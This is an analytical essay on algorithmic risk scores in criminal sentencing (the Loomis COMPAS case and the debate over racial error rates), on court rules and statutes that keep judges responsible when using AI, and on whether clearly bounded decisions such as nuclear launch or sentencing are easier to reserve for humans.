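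A score of 8 places the offender in a group of people with similar histories, much as a car insurer groups drivers. It does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

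### Secrecy, group data and gender

Loomis first argued that using the risk score violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In Wisconsin, that right includes checking the background report, but Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not see how it weighed the facts about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers.

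That deals with the inputs but not the calculation. If the software gave arrests twice the intended weight, Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests and still have the wrong score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an article that reconstructs parts of the formula from public data, suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. It is also unclear how much accuracy courts gain by using a secret formula. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a separate opinion, cited a study in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

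The court had mixed evidence on the general accuracy of COMPAS. A 2007 review for California's prison department found little evidence that COMPAS measured what it was supposed to, but a 2010 study for the same department found it reliable, and New York found its accuracy satisfactory. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS for the whole state in 2012 but had not yet completed a study of its own offenders. The justices said they were not able to judge the research.

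Loomis's second argument was that a score drawn from group data denies the defendant an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score were the determinative factor, but thought that a score considered alongside other evidence gives the judge more complete information. This view has some merit, since judges already generalise when they assume that people with long records tend to reoffend, and the court was worried about leaving such matters to intuition.

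The third argument was that COMPAS takes gender into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on it. Data from Broward County, Florida, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, support the court's point about accuracy. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that 61% of men rated high risk there reoffended within two years, against 48% of women with the same rating. Loomis had argued, however, that even an accurate generalisation about men may be unconstitutional. The court did not fully address this, partly because he had not brought an equal protection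 claim.

### What judges may do with a score

The justices unanimously upheld the sentence and set rules for future cases. A judge may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of probation. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Even in assessing whether supervision would be safe, the judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

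Any background report with a COMPAS score must now carry written cautions, which the court expected to change as research progressed:

- Northpointe keeps the formula secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
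- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court allows judges to use risk scores to divert people from prison, which is hard to reconcile with its ban on using scores to decide who goes there. Suppose two offenders are both bound for prison and differ only in their scores, 2 and 9. The judge may send the first to a treatment programme because of the low score, while the second goes to prison. The score is the only reason the two outcomes differ. The court could correctly reply that both were bound for prison because of their crime, but the second offender might still have avoided prison with a lower score.

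Horne's own words also fit poorly with the rules, because he had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, which comes close to naming them as a reason for prison. The court still concluded, largely from his own later statement, that he had given the score "little or no weight".

### One factor or the deciding factor

Suppose the seriousness of the offence favours prison, the offender's clean record favours probation, and the judge cannot decide between them. A high score then leads the judge to choose prison, where a low score would have led to probation. The judge can still give the explanation the court requires, because the score was only one of three factors and the seriousness of the offence independently supports a prison sentence.

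If "determinative" means the outcome would have been different without the score, the rule forbids this sentence. It also forbids every other sentence that the score changes, which leaves little reason to show the score to the judge. If "determinative" means the judge considered nothing else, the rule forbids almost nothing, because every sentencing involves an offence and nearly always a personal history. The court presumably meant something in between, but it did not specify how much weight a judge may give the score.

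Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She used dictionary definitions, under which to rely is to be dependent and to consider is to observe, contemplate or weigh. But a factor that a judge weighs can decide a close case, so her distinction does not resolve such cases either. It also depends on the judge's state of mind, which nobody else can observe. The main evidence in *Loomis* was Horne's statement that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and he made it while defending that sentence. He may well have been right, since even Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS. But people who have seen a number cannot easily know what they would have decided without it. Experiments can measure how scores affect judges in general, but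 not whether a score changed one past sentence.

Abrahamson's proposal is easier to enforce. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so an appeals court could at least check whether they had. Judges might come to recite a standard paragraph, but a judge who has to explain why a score fits a particular defendant is more likely to notice when it does not. She also admitted that the court did not understand COMPAS well and "needed all the help it could get." The justices had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief, then repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers.

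### Error rates by race

In May 2016, seven weeks before the ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Its reporters matched the scores to later criminal records and counted anyone booked into jail for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table shows their results for black and white defendants, drawn from a sample of 7,214 people of all races.

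| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as similar white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating, and white reoffenders were much more likely than black reoffenders to have received a low rating. Northpointe replied that the last row is the right test. If a rating means about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, a judge who reads it has no reason to treat the two groups differently.

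Both sides could point to the same table because their standards conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation that holds for any rating of this kind:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it does not rate high risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

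In each of two hypothetical groups of 100 defendants, the tool rates 60% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of its high-risk ratings are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 30 | 18 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50, or 40% | 12 of 70, or 17% |

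Non-reoffenders in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in Group B to be rated high risk, although the tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's standard. To raise Group B's false positive rate to 40%, the tool would have to rate 28 of the group's 70 non-reoffenders as high risk. A high rating would then be correct for only 18 of the 46 people who received one in Group B (39%), and judges would have good reason to give it less weight for that group.

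Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three fairness conditions. A given score should mean the same thing in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not reoffend. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates. The result also applies to risk estimates made by people, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict, though it is harder to see because judges do not usually write their estimates down.

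The theorem shows that some gap is unavoidable, but it does not clear COMPAS, because a more accurate tool could make fewer errors in both groups. The base rates may also be misleading, because they count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important mistake in the two-year datasets, so ProPublica's exact figures also need some caution.

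Which error matters most depends on what happens to people with high scores. If they go to prison for longer, a false positive deprives someone of liberty. Chouldechova notes that a high score may be a benefit if it instead brings help to avoid reoffending. This is a good argument for the limits in *Loomis*, which steer judges towards using scores for supervision and treatment rather than to set the length of a sentence. The written caution about minority offenders is less useful, because a judge learns from it that there may be a problem but not how far to discount a particular defendant's score.

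### Indiana before, Canada after

Wisconsin's judges borrowed much of their approach from the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, 20, was sentenced to six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen property as a habitual offender. The trial judge had mentioned his high score on another risk tool, the LSI-R, whose manual says it "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The Indiana court held that such tools "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. A score cannot count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or set the overall length of a sentence, but it can help a judge decide whether to suspend part of the sentence and how to design probation.

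Under *Malenchik*, a risk score can be neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a companion case, decided the same day, in which the defendant complained that the trial court had not treated his relatively low score as mitigating.

Before *Loomis*, the Indiana Supreme Court had been much more enthusiastic about risk scores than Wisconsin's would be. It said judges should consider the scores where possible, and it required no written warnings. *Loomis* therefore tightened the existing approach, though critics of COMPAS remember it mainly as a defeat.

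The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case about prison decisions rather than sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to the prison service's use of five psychological and actuarial tools developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. Officials had used some of the results in decisions about his security level, parole and escorted absences. They had known since 2000 of concerns about the tools' validity for Indigenous inmates but had done no research to check whether the tools were valid for them.

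The court declared, by seven votes to two, that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders accurate. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about him or about Indigenous inmates generally. In Wisconsin, the lack of a local study had led only to a line in the written cautions, while a similar gap in Canada put the government in breach of the law.

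The difference is probably due more to the statute than to the judges. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, as Loomis's had. Ewert could not show that the tools were irrational for Indigenous inmates or overstated their risk. A legislature may therefore do more to make scores reliable by requiring that they be tested than defendants can through constitutional claims. Ewert's victory was still limited, because he would have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision about him, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary of *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018).

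### The US Supreme Court's refusal

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and in March 2017 the justices invited the federal government to give its views. The government advised against taking the case. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government accepted that risk scores raise "novel constitutional questions that may merit this Court's attention in a future case". But it thought *Loomis* was a poor case for answering them, because Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes and Horne would have imposed the same sentence without it. The US Supreme Court's docket shows that the justices denied the petition on 26 June.

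A denial means only that fewer than four of the nine justices wanted to review the case. In 1950 Justice Frankfurter quoted the statement that a denial "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits". The Supreme Court therefore did not approve COMPAS or Wisconsin's reasoning. *Loomis* remained binding on Wisconsin's courts, but courts elsewhere could choose whether to follow it.

The government's second reason could keep the question away from the Supreme Court for a long time. Under *Loomis*, a careful judge will always name other factors that support the sentence, which makes the case a poor test. A better test case would need a judge who admitted that the score had changed the sentence.

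### Why Loomis is not a reservation

Wisconsin law already left sentencing to the judge, and nobody in *Loomis* proposed giving that decision to COMPAS. The only dispute was over what the judge could consider before sentencing, and the court accepted a machine's assessment as advice. The court reserved nothing new for humans, which it could have done by, for example, requiring a person to assess the risk. Courts have since taken a similar approach to generative AI.

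The ban on determinative scores comes closest to reserving sentencing for humans, because a judge who simply adopted the score would be handing over the decision. The ban is also legally binding, unlike the pledges on nuclear launch. But most of the court's worries concerned the tool's quality: its secrecy, the lack of a local study and the possible racial disparity. The court expected better tools and more research to ease these concerns. Only the objection to sentencing people on group data would still apply to a tool that was open, validated and as accurate as possible.

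Indiana's judges had come closer to stating the principle. In a 2008 case, they disapproved of "any effort to force a sentence to result from some algorithm". They were objecting to mechanical formulas based on the number and definition of a defendant's crimes. Two years later, in *Malenchik*, they quoted that case and found no conflict between its view and letting a judge consider a risk score.

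## Court rules and laws that keep judges as the decision-makers

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use a risk score. Language models raise a larger problem because they can draft the whole ruling. Nearly every court and legislature that has addressed this leaves the ruling to the judge. They disagree about how much of the earlier work a judge may delegate to a model, and about what should happen to a judge who delegates too much.

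Many judges started using AI before they had rules for it. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a 2023 UNESCO survey of people who work in courts. Up to 44% had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines.

### Guidance

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. Under the latest version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name" and must always read the underlying documents. They may use generative AI as a secondary tool and normally don't have to tell the parties. The guidance doesn't state that only a judge may decide a case, presumably because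 the judiciary took that for granted.

The English judges advise against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This objection has weakened as the models have improved, but judges' personal responsibility does not depend on how good the software is.

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate, which had asked about two judges' faulty rulings. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution when using AI for novel legal questions. The office calls these recommendations "suggestions" and leaves individual courts to consider which tasks to allow.

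In its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Canada's Federal Court promised not to use AI "in making its judgments and orders, without first engaging in public consultations". The promise covers the court's reasoning on each issue the parties raise, as well as the outcome. But the court could still use AI for these purposes after consulting the public.

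UNESCO and the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) have also published guidelines. UNESCO's place human judgement at the centre of judicial decisions, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. CEPEJ's more specific *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) would guarantee access to a human judge, prohibit the total automation of rulings, and let judges opt out of receiving AI suggestions. CEPEJ also wants courts to use only models that show how they reach their results. Read strictly, that would exclude today's language models, even though the guidelines are about using them.

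CEPEJ argues that only people should judge whether a law is constitutional, even if AI became capable of it, because the answer affects how citizens have chosen to govern themselves.

### Court rules and policies

The best-known American court rule on generative AI is rule 10.430, in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). It required every state court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must forbid staff to enter confidential information into public systems and require them to check what the software produces. It covers judges only "for any task outside their adjudicative role", so it does not govern how they decide cases.

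California has a separate standard for judges' rulings, in which every item begins with "should". For example, judges should verify AI material and should consider whether to disclose it. Neither the standard nor the binding rule forbids a judge to let AI decide a case. The binding rule covers a judge's emails but not the judge's rulings, possibly because the council wanted to avoid interfering with judicial independence.

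Under the New York State Unified Court System's interim AI policy, judges "may not delegate their judicial decision-making responsibilities to any other person or entity" (*Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025). The court system bases this ban on its existing conduct rules, which it can enforce through discipline. It also requires training and limits everyone to a list of approved products. The Illinois Supreme Court (2024) holds judges responsible for their decisions but is more welcoming of AI. It considers its existing rules sufficient and states that the use of AI "should not be discouraged".

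In July 2025, India's Kerala High Court adopted the plainest prohibition, which covers the district courts it supervises. According to NDTV's *Kerala High Court bans AI tools for decision making in district judiciary*, judges there may not use AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgement". Because the ban includes "findings", judges must decide the facts themselves as well as the result. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) places the policy in the context of individual experiments, such as a judge in another Indian high court consulting ChatGPT in a bail case.

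Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises most of the country's courts, passed Resolution 615 in March 2025. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* summarises it as allowing judges to use AI while they remain responsible for the final decision. The resolution also bars courts from using systems whose results people cannot review, or systems that predict reoffending from someone's personality or behaviour as a ground for a ruling. A Brazilian judge therefore could not cite a COMPAS score as a reason for a sentence.

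China's Supreme People's Court made the broadest promise in a December 2022 opinion. The court said that AI may not decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and that its output may serve only as a reference. But in the same opinion it asked for software that warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. Satterthwaite, drawing on a 2021 study, reports that Chinese courts use AI to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges an incentive to conform. Those judges are free to decide differently but may face consequences if they do.

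### Statutes and constitutional rulings

Since 1978, France's data protection act has barred courts from basing a decision that involves assessing someone's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. For most other decisions with legal effects, the act forbids automated processing only as the sole basis. The provision on courts omits the word "sole", so a human signature does not make such a decision lawful. It is less clear whether a French judge could look at a personality score and then base the sentence on something else.

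This provision protects the people who appear before judges. It is often confused with a later French law, from 2019, that protects judges from profiling by banning the use of data to analyse or predict how individual judges rule.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Article 22 would therefore allow a parliament to authorise automated court rulings with such safeguards, but the parliament would still have to respect the right to a fair trial. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

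The word "solely" seems to exempt any decision that a person has approved. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a judge who nearly always adopts the software's recommendation, but the case was not about judges.

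The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI for courts as a product-safety matter. It classes as high-risk any AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Suppliers of such tools must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, and courts may then use them. The act comes closest to reserving decisions for humans in a recital stating that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help to interpret the act but create no duties of their own. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

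In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family fees, and included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in the ruling. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached a reasoned decision before consulting the program. It held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and ordered the country's judicial council to write guidelines, which the council adopted that December.

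A Virginia statute in force since July 2025 requires the responsible official to make each decision in a criminal case, from pretrial detention to parole, and prohibits making any of them without a human decision-maker. The official may consult an AI recommendation, which the defence can challenge.

### Which bans have stalled

As these examples show, legislatures and courts on several continents have adopted rules that reserve rulings for a person, and some of these rules are binding. They met little resistance because hardly anyone was proposing to appoint a machine as judge.

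Campaigners have had less success keeping algorithmic output out of judges' case files. From 2021 Fair Trials, later joined by dozens of other groups, campaigned for the AI Act to ban predictive systems in policing and criminal justice. The final act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. It permits most other tools, including those for judges, subject to its requirements for high-risk systems. Satterthwaite recommends that predictive analytics "should never be used as a basis for prosecution or detention", but a special rapporteur's recommendations do not bind states.

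France and Brazil are counterexamples because they restrict an input. Both restrictions are narrow. The French provision concerns personality, so it did not prevent the justice ministry from starting work in 2020 on DataJust, an algorithm to estimate compensation for injuries. France's highest administrative court upheld the project, but the ministry abandoned it in early 2022 because it was too complex. The restrictions may also have been easier to adopt because neither country's courts relied on reoffending scores at the time. A legislature in the United States would have to take tools away from courts that already use them.

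The Colombian ruling is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears. The Constitutional Court stated a firm principle against replacing judges with AI, but it upheld the decision it was reviewing and accepted AI as an aid.

### When drafting becomes deciding

Three of the texts are detailed enough to compare task by task.

| Task | England and Wales | New York | CEPEJ |
|---|---|---|---|
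| Summaries | Useful if accurate | Useful, but users must check any summary that others will rely on | Useful if the judge verifies them |
| Legal research | Poor for finding anything the judge cannot verify | General-purpose tools unsuitable; output from legal databases needs checking | Allowed in a late phase, after successful trials |
| Drafts | Emails and memoranda; no rule on judgments | First drafts of documents; general-purpose tools unsuitable for legal writing | Routine orders, and later full drafts in highly standardised cases |
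| Weighing evidence and deciding | Judge must engage with the evidence directly | Never | Never |

The boundary in the bottom row is less clear than it looks, because a judge can cross it while doing only what the other rows allow. Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant who stopped paying rent because of mould. The software summarises 200 pages, gives the mould one line, and drafts an eviction order in which every fact and citation is correct. The judge checks them all and signs, but the software's summary has already determined how little the mould counts.

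Satterthwaite makes the same point about summaries that leave out or play down evidence, and concludes that having a human in the loop is often not enough to show that the judge decided independently. She also doubts the usual remedy, verification, because a judge who repeats all the software's work loses the time it was supposed to save, and no judge can inspect the model for flawed or discriminatory data. The English duty to read the underlying documents would solve the problem in the eviction case, provided the judge reads them before the draft, so that the draft doesn't influence what the judge looks for.

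Judges already sign rulings that law clerks drafted, and few people call that delegation. Relying on a language model's summary is similar, except that a judge can ask a clerk why a summary gave evidence of mould only one line and expect the real reason. A model may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it wrote the summary. Clerks also differ in what they emphasise, whereas if a thousand judges use the same model, its habits of emphasis could become something like a legal rule that nobody adopted.

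One way to draw the boundary is by whether the judge decides before consulting AI. The Colombian judge's use of a chatbot was acceptable because the judge had already reached a decision. A court could require judges to note a provisional outcome before they open a draft, so that they at least have their own view to compare with it. None of the leading texts requires this. Without such a record, the Colombian test, like Wisconsin's rule on scores, depends largely on the judge's own account.

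Pressure on judges to agree with the software matters as much as the draft it produces. Satterthwaite reports that UNESCO fears judges will start explaining in their reasons why they did not follow the software. CEPEJ therefore wants judges to be free to depart from AI suggestions without giving specific reasons, and wants designers not to make the software as persuasive as possible. Yet CEPEJ also suggests that procedural law should determine in advance when the system runs, so that judges need not switch it on, which is hard to reconcile with a right to opt out.

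The texts also differ on disclosure. CEPEJ holds that the parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling AI helped produce, while English judges do not normally have to disclose that they used AI. Without disclosure, the tenant would have no reason to ask about the summary on appeal.

### Cases with little or no judging

In some proceedings the human role is already small, mostly because there is little to decide. German courts have used computers since the 1980s to issue payment orders for debts without examining whether the money is owed. A debtor who objects in time gets an ordinary case before a judge. In 2022 the British Parliament created a procedure for England and Wales in which people accused of certain minor offences, such as fare evasion, can plead guilty online and accept a fixed penalty. The computer system then records the conviction without a magistrate. Neither procedure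 needs AI, since the software does not assess anyone.

In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that the country had ever had a "robot judge" project, or even the ambition for one. *Wired* had reported in 2019 that the ministry wanted a robot judge for contract disputes worth less than €7,000, and the story still circulates. The ministry said it was exploring more automation of payment orders, much like Germany's. CEPEJ recommends pilot projects in similar areas, including payment orders, small claims and standard fines where all the evidence is in documents, but would keep a human decision in each case.

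Private arbitration has gone further than the courts in using AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The system summarises each side's claims, and the parties are asked to confirm that the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and signs the award.

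The association describes this as keeping a human in the loop, and formally the arbitrator decides. In practice, the software completes every step before the decision, which none of the court texts would allow in a contested case. This is easier to defend because the parties consent and can correct the summary, a step that might have saved the tenant in the eviction example. But courts review arbitral awards only on narrow grounds, so an arbitrator who approves too quickly may be the last person to look at the merits. France allows online arbitration as long as it isn't based solely on automated processing. The American service would probably satisfy that rule because the arbitrator signs the award.

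### Whether there is a right to a human judge

Human rights treaties guarantee the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. They don't specify that the tribunal must be human, since their drafters had no reason to consider anything else. Satterthwaite holds that the right requires access to a human judge. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), a Polish journal article, argues that the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already imply this requirement, and that states should make it explicit.

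Some of the judges Satterthwaite consulted thought family cases need human understanding, and some thought a criminal defendant's dignity requires a person to determine guilt. Others argued that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasons, which is now the least convincing of these claims. Pakistan's Supreme Court, in a 2025 ruling she quotes, said legitimacy depends on the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened". Satterthwaite adds that judges must sometimes depart from the usual approach to do justice, while software trained on past cases tends to follow it. She would extend the right to small claims, because a small sum can matter a great deal to the person owed it.

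The American legal scholar Aziz Huq made the most developed case against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examined four possible grounds for it: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part in decisions and being given reasons, that the state owes people reasoned and individual treatment, and that machine decisions harm third parties. He concluded that none justifies a general right. Human decision-makers also err, generalise and give reasons that do not reflect their real motives. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and would base the limits of automation on what predictive tools can technically do.

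Huq's argument is strong where the human alternative is slow or careless, because a creditor who waits eight years for a human judge gains little from the right to one. Satterthwaite herself notes that Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and that many people there would accept some risk from AI to speed them up.

But calibration requires something to check the decision against. Later arrests provide an imperfect check on risk scores, but no later event shows whether a judge interpreted a contract correctly or gave the right weight to a child's wish to live with one parent. Huq's substitute therefore suits bail and parole better than most of what judges do. *The Use of AI in Canadian Courts* makes the related argument that judges weigh human and emotional considerations and the wider effects of their rulings, which mechanical decision-making does not replicate. Better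 prediction does not settle who should decide a case when the correct answer depends partly on what a community wants its law to be.

Supporters of the right also have a problem, because "access" to a human judge could mean either a human decision from the start or an automated decision with the right to object. The second is much cheaper, and Germany's payment orders already work that way. But it protects only people who read their post, understand the order and respond before the deadline, and those who don't are likely to include many of the poorer litigants whom Satterthwaite wants to protect.

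## Whether a clearly bounded decision is easier to reserve

Reserving a decision for a human may succeed more readily when the decision is discrete. Courts and several nuclear powers have kept the final decision for a person without much argument, while 13 years of talks in Geneva have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons. An identifiable person issues a launch order or a court ruling at an identifiable moment, and the outcome is clearly separate from the steps before it, whereas a drone campaign has none of these features.

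"Succeeds" could mean that diplomats can easily word the pledge, that governments adopt it, or that governments behave differently afterwards. A clear boundary might help with only one of these.

### What makes a decision discrete

It is tempting to call a boundary clear because it held. A fair test needs features that someone could check before knowing how the negotiations ended:

- The decision is one act, such as a signature or a coded order, that a witness could date.
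- One identifiable person has the power to make it.
- It comes up rarely.
- There is a clear before and after, so nobody can dispute whether it has happened yet.
- It has no acceptable partial form. If people already tolerate machines that do a little of the same thing, a rule has to specify how much is too much.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

The theory behind the hypothesis comes from research on bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagined two people who can share $100 once they agree how to divide it. To the nearest cent there are 9,999 possible divisions, so two people guessing blindly would almost never match. In practice they look for a division that stands out, often half each, and each expects the other to do the same. Such an option is called a focal point. It need not be fair, and a sign on a blackboard giving $80 to one and $20 to the other might work just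 as well.

Schelling thought that enemies find limits in war the same way. The main powers in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, through a largely tacit understanding. "Some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". A rule that allowed gas only to defenders might have made sense, but each side would have had to guess that the other had the same rule in mind. Partial rules also invite evasion. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that in 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released it from canisters instead.

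Schelling made the same argument about small nuclear weapons, which some strategists considered just another form of artillery. He accepted that there was no sharp physical difference between the two, but argued that a shared expectation that armies would not use nuclear weapons set them apart. Any looser limit, based on size, range or target, would have been only one of many possible limits. He proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that few people, if any, would match an answer that wasn't a simple, qualitative limit.

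Governments would more naturally settle on "a human must decide on nuclear launch" than on a limit to how long a munition may search for its own targets, because any time limit is arbitrary. Sixty minutes is no more natural than 45, and a government whose munition flies for 90 can reasonably ask why the limit should be 60. Schelling also wanted limits that nobody could cross without an overt act, so that both sides would know the agreement was in danger. An army that lets a munition search for 65 minutes instead of 60 breaks the limit without an overt act.

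Requiring a person to decide avoids the problem of defining AI, although the rule must still define what it means to decide. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI. In a later journal article, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue that states could still prohibit some military uses of AI if it were clear which ones.

The theory fits Geneva imperfectly. Schelling was writing chiefly about enemies who cannot talk freely, whereas diplomats can talk at length and write down any number they agree on. He believed that focal points also matter in open negotiation, but not that they settle it. A continuum makes agreement harder, but still possible. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to keep their largest warships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75, which players in Schelling's game would not have converged on, and naval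 limits lasted for 14 years.

### Five decisions compared

The frequencies in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Decision | One act | One holder | How often | Clear before and after | No acceptable partial form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Mostly | Never since 1945 | Yes | Yes |
| Individual attack | Depends on the weapon | Depends on the weapon | Hundreds or thousands a day in a major war | Depends on the weapon | No |
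| Targeting campaign | No | No | A few a decade for a major power | No | No |
| Sentence | Yes | Yes | About a million a year for felonies in the United States | Yes | Mostly |
| Bail decision | Yes | Mostly | Several million a year in the United States | Partly | No |

An American president would order a nuclear launch with a single authenticated message, and limiting a machine to one small warhead would not reassure people about letting it launch. It is less clear who holds the decision. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so the prime minister who made the decision may be dead when the missiles leave. Russia's Perimeter system also makes it hard to say who holds the decision.

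How clearly a decision to attack is bounded depends on the weapon. When a pilot fires a missile at a chosen tank, it is clear what the act is, who decides on it and when. If a munition searches for targets on its own, the act could be its release or its dive onto a target, and several officers may have chosen the area, the hour and the type of target. Governments also accept automatic air defences, so any rule reserving attack decisions for humans has to make an exception for them.

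A targeting campaign lasts for weeks or months, and commanders, analysts and lawyers add and remove targets throughout. Campaigns are rare, but that doesn't make the decision easier to reserve for humans, because nobody can point to the moment when it is made.

A judge pronounces a sentence in open court on a date that the clerk records. Frequency is the only feature that clearly makes sentencing hard to reserve. American state courts sentenced about 1.1 million people for felonies in 2006, though the number has probably fallen since. Sentencing is partly automated in some marginal cases, such as the fixed penalties that some defendants in England can accept online.

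Bail is a less clearly bounded decision. In parts of the United States, a jail can release people who pay an amount set by a printed schedule before any judge has seen them, and a judge can change the conditions later. American jails take in about seven million people a year, though not all of them get a bail hearing.

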